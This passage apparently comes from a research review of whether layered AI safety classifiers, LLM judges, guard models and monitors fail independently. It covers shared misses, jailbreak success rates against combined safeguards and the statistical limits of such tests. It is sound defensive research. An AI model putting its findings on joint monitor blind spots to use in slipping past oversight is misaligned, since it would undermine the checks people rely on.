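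Resampling the data doesn't solve this problem. When Yang drew bootstrap samples of the 560 actions for a combination with two joint misses, 13.7% of the samples contained neither miss. This is close to the expected rate, since a sample of 560 drawn with replacement leaves out two particular cases with probability (1 − 2/560)⁵⁶⁰, or 13.5%.

The rule of five applies to estimates, and a smaller count can still be strong evidence of dependence. When "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet share five misses, against 1.4 expected if their misses were independent. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.005, because GPT-5.5 missed only eight actions and Sonnet missed five of them. We can be fairly confident that the two judges are dependent, but we don't know precisely how dependent they are.

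Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same difficulty when they repeated their experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily than Vicuna-7B. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded for about 15 of the 100 behaviours, compared with 74 before. The three baseline values of phi were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. With 15 successes in each run, every extra behaviour that two runs share raises phi by about 0.08, so a difference of about four behaviours is enough to produce this range.

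After two runs, the baseline was 0.504 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna-7B. With a third run, the average baseline fell to 0.304, and eight of the 21 pairs exceeded it. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the comparison has no value on this model and that nobody should rely on a baseline from a single pair of runs.

On Vicuna-7B, attacks succeeded 3% of the time against their guard model and about 74% of the time against most of the other safeguards. At those failure rates, phi can't exceed about 0.10. The guard model's phi with the other safeguards was between 0.014 and 0.110. Although these values look close to independence, the highest is consistent with the other safeguard failing on every behaviour that beat the guard model.

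The monitor study also includes rare misses, but doesn't report how many of them each pair of monitors shared. WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and the attention probe each missed about 1% of the 647 bluntly worded requests, or six or seven. Two independent monitors with that many misses would share 0.06 misses on average, so we would have learned almost nothing from finding no joint misses.

Wrong labels also matter more when failures are rare. Alotaibi and Ahmed used another language model to classify each answer as harmful or not, and its classification changed on 4.7% of repeated identical calls. That hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 3% and 74%. In a test like the one of A and B, where we expect 0.6 joint misses, one wrong label could create or remove the only joint miss.

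### The failed test of near-independence

Since the rule filter showed no significant dependence on any judge, Yang used an equivalence test to try to show that the filter and each judge were close to independent. Yang counted any odds ratio between 0.5 and 2 as close to independent. When choosing these bounds, Yang had already analysed an older set of verdicts and knew that one pair's odds ratio there was 2.19. But Yang recorded the bounds before calculating any equivalence results, and kept them.

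To pass, a pair's entire 90% interval had to be inside the bounds:

| Rule filter paired with | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 | 0.70 to 2.74 |
| Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 | 0.81 to 2.61 |
| Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 | 0.34 to 1.62 |
| Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 | 0.51 to 1.59 |

Only the last interval, for Sonnet with "review" counted as a miss, is inside the bounds, and that result was no longer significant after Yang corrected for testing four pairs (p = 0.18). With "review" counted as a catch, three of the four pairs had too few joint misses to pass even with an estimated odds ratio of exactly 1. Yang therefore reports that the data did not establish independence, although they showed no dependence.

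For safety, only the upper bound of each interval matters. The intervals for Opus and Sonnet stay below 2 under both definitions, which is some evidence that their pooled dependence on the rule filter is at most modest. This evidence is limited to Yang's mixture of actions. If "review" counts as a catch, grouping the actions by source raises the odds ratio to 2.2 for Opus and 1.7 for Sonnet, though neither differs significantly from 1.

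A second test passed any pair whose phi was between −0.30 and 0.30. Yang took the 0.30 from the lowest correlation in the first version of Alotaibi and colleagues' experiment. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio is 8.6. Yang had included the judge pairs as a check and discarded the test because a clearly dependent pair could pass it. With miss rates of 1.4% and 17%, these two judges can't have a phi above 0.27, so they would have passed even if Sonnet had missed everything GPT-5.5 missed.

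### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

These are Yang's estimates of the share of the judges' excess joint misses that difficulty explained, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Classifiers used to score difficulty | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% (45.0 to 62.7) | 61.8% (54.9 to 68.7) |
| The other two judges and the rule filter | 31.8% (21.3 to 42.3) | 48.1% (39.7 to 56.6) |

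The two intervals in the first column do not overlap. They account only for the uncertainty from the limited number of actions, and the choice of classifiers for the difficulty score matters more. Yang first reported a lower bound of about 47% but withdrew it after finding that the score included a judge that had seen the descriptions of the actions. Yang now considers the share impossible to determine from these data and warns against treating the rest of the overlap as proof of a shared flaw.

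Alotaibi and Ahmed scored difficulty by attacks on the unprotected model. On Vicuna-7B, adjusting for this score reduced the average phi of the fifteen pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, the reduction was 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. They attribute the difference to the model, since the choice of behaviour matters more when attacks on most behaviours succeed.

Part of the difference may come from a less reliable difficulty score, which would leave more of the overlap unexplained. Three attacks per behaviour allow only four possible scores, and the results on Llama-2 varied much more from run to run.

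### What a second safeguard added

An extra safeguard may add little for reasons other than dependence. Yang took each group of three judges and counted how many of their joint misses the rule filter or the remaining judge would catch. When "review" counted as a miss, the rule filter caught a total of 86 across the four possible groups, and the remaining judge caught 22. When "review" counted as a catch, the totals were 31 and 21.

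Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud systems to the filter. Its own misses fell from 78 to 62, but it still caught the same 86, because the judges had already caught nearly everything the new rules caught. Lowering a classifier's own miss rate can therefore leave the number of joint misses unchanged.

In the monitor study, false alarms were a bigger obstacle to combining monitors than dependence was. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best pair missed 163, because each monitor needed a stricter threshold to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%. If the two monitors had been independent, they would still have missed 149, only four fewer than the single monitor.

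Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked some combinations directly. They predicted from the separate attacks that the six safeguards other than the guard model would all fail on 47% of behaviours. All six actually failed on 57%, while the best of them alone failed on 65%. They tested four pairs in the same way, and none failed less often than its better member. With the guard model included, all seven safeguards failed in 7 of 300 attempts, compared with a predicted 5, but there were too few failures to test the prediction.

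### Earlier detectors

Yang notes that Bishop, Gashi and colleagues studied the same question for antivirus engines in 2011 and 2013. They ran several commercial products on the same inputs and measured how much combining the products improved detection.

A more recent study from computer security has far more data than any of the AI safety studies. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two classifiers that rate the severity of network activity. Both were wrong on 13.4% of 82,332 cases, compared with 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The classifiers use quite different methods but the same training data and features. When the team made one classifier slightly more accurate, the phi correlation between their errors rose from 0.584 to 0.612. These errors include false alarms, so the figures can't be compared directly with joint misses.

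### Why the results cannot be pooled

All three AI studies found that multiplying separate failure rates usually underestimates how often classifiers fail together. The most promising exception is Yang's rule filter, which works very differently from an LLM judge. But when Yang also tried it on 558 risky code snippets collected by another team, the filter missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs that included the filter scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test.

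Averaging the three studies' correlations would have no clear meaning because the studies count different events. Yang counts wrong verdicts on fixed actions, and Alotaibi and Ahmed count harmful answers from a model under attack. The monitor study counts misses only among requests chosen for how one model responded to them. Each test set also has a different mix of easy and hard cases, which affects the pooled dependence.

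The pairs within one study aren't separate experiments. Yang's ten pairs come from five classifiers and the same 560 actions, so one unusual judge affects four pairs. Miss rates can also change a lot with the model version. When Yang collected the verdicts again with fixed versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 actions, while Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the main test. The dependence between classifiers changed less than the miss rates did. Pairs that included the rule filter were again close to independent, unlike pairs of judges.

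Yang published every classifier's verdict on every action, and the monitor study's data include each monitor's score for each request. Other researchers can therefore build complete miss tables for any pair of classifiers within either study. To compare a judge from one study with a probe from the other, they would have to run both on the same cases.
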